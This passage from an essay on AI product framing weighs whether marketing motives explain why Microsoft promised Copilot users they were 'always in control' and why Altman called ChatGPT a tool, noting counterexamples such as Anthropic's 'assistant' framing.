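All of this shows that developers had a motive, but not that it shaped their choice of words. The best evidence for that link is Microsoft's launch post for 365 Copilot, which told users that they were "always in control". The post was an advertisement, and Microsoft needed to persuade both the employers who would pay for Copilot and the staff who would have to use it, some of whom worried that it would replace them. A product that drafts documents for a person to approve is much easier to introduce into an office than one that competes with the person. The promise of control was clearly meant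 to help sell Copilot.

The explanation works less well for Altman's remarks about ChatGPT. OpenAI could not serve the customers it already had, and in early 2023 it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Those people did not need Altman's ABC interview to persuade them. Not every company thought "tool" was the best word for selling a chatbot, either. Anthropic called Claude an assistant from the start and gave it a human name, and by 2025 Microsoft was publishing articles about AI as a teammate.

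Altman was not especially reassuring about work, either. When David Remnick asked him about jobs in 2023, he said that people would have "much more powerful tools", which would greatly increase what each person could do. He added that they would also "raise the bar on what a person needs to do" to be a productive member of society. He would probably have left out the second point if he had only wanted workers to welcome the product.
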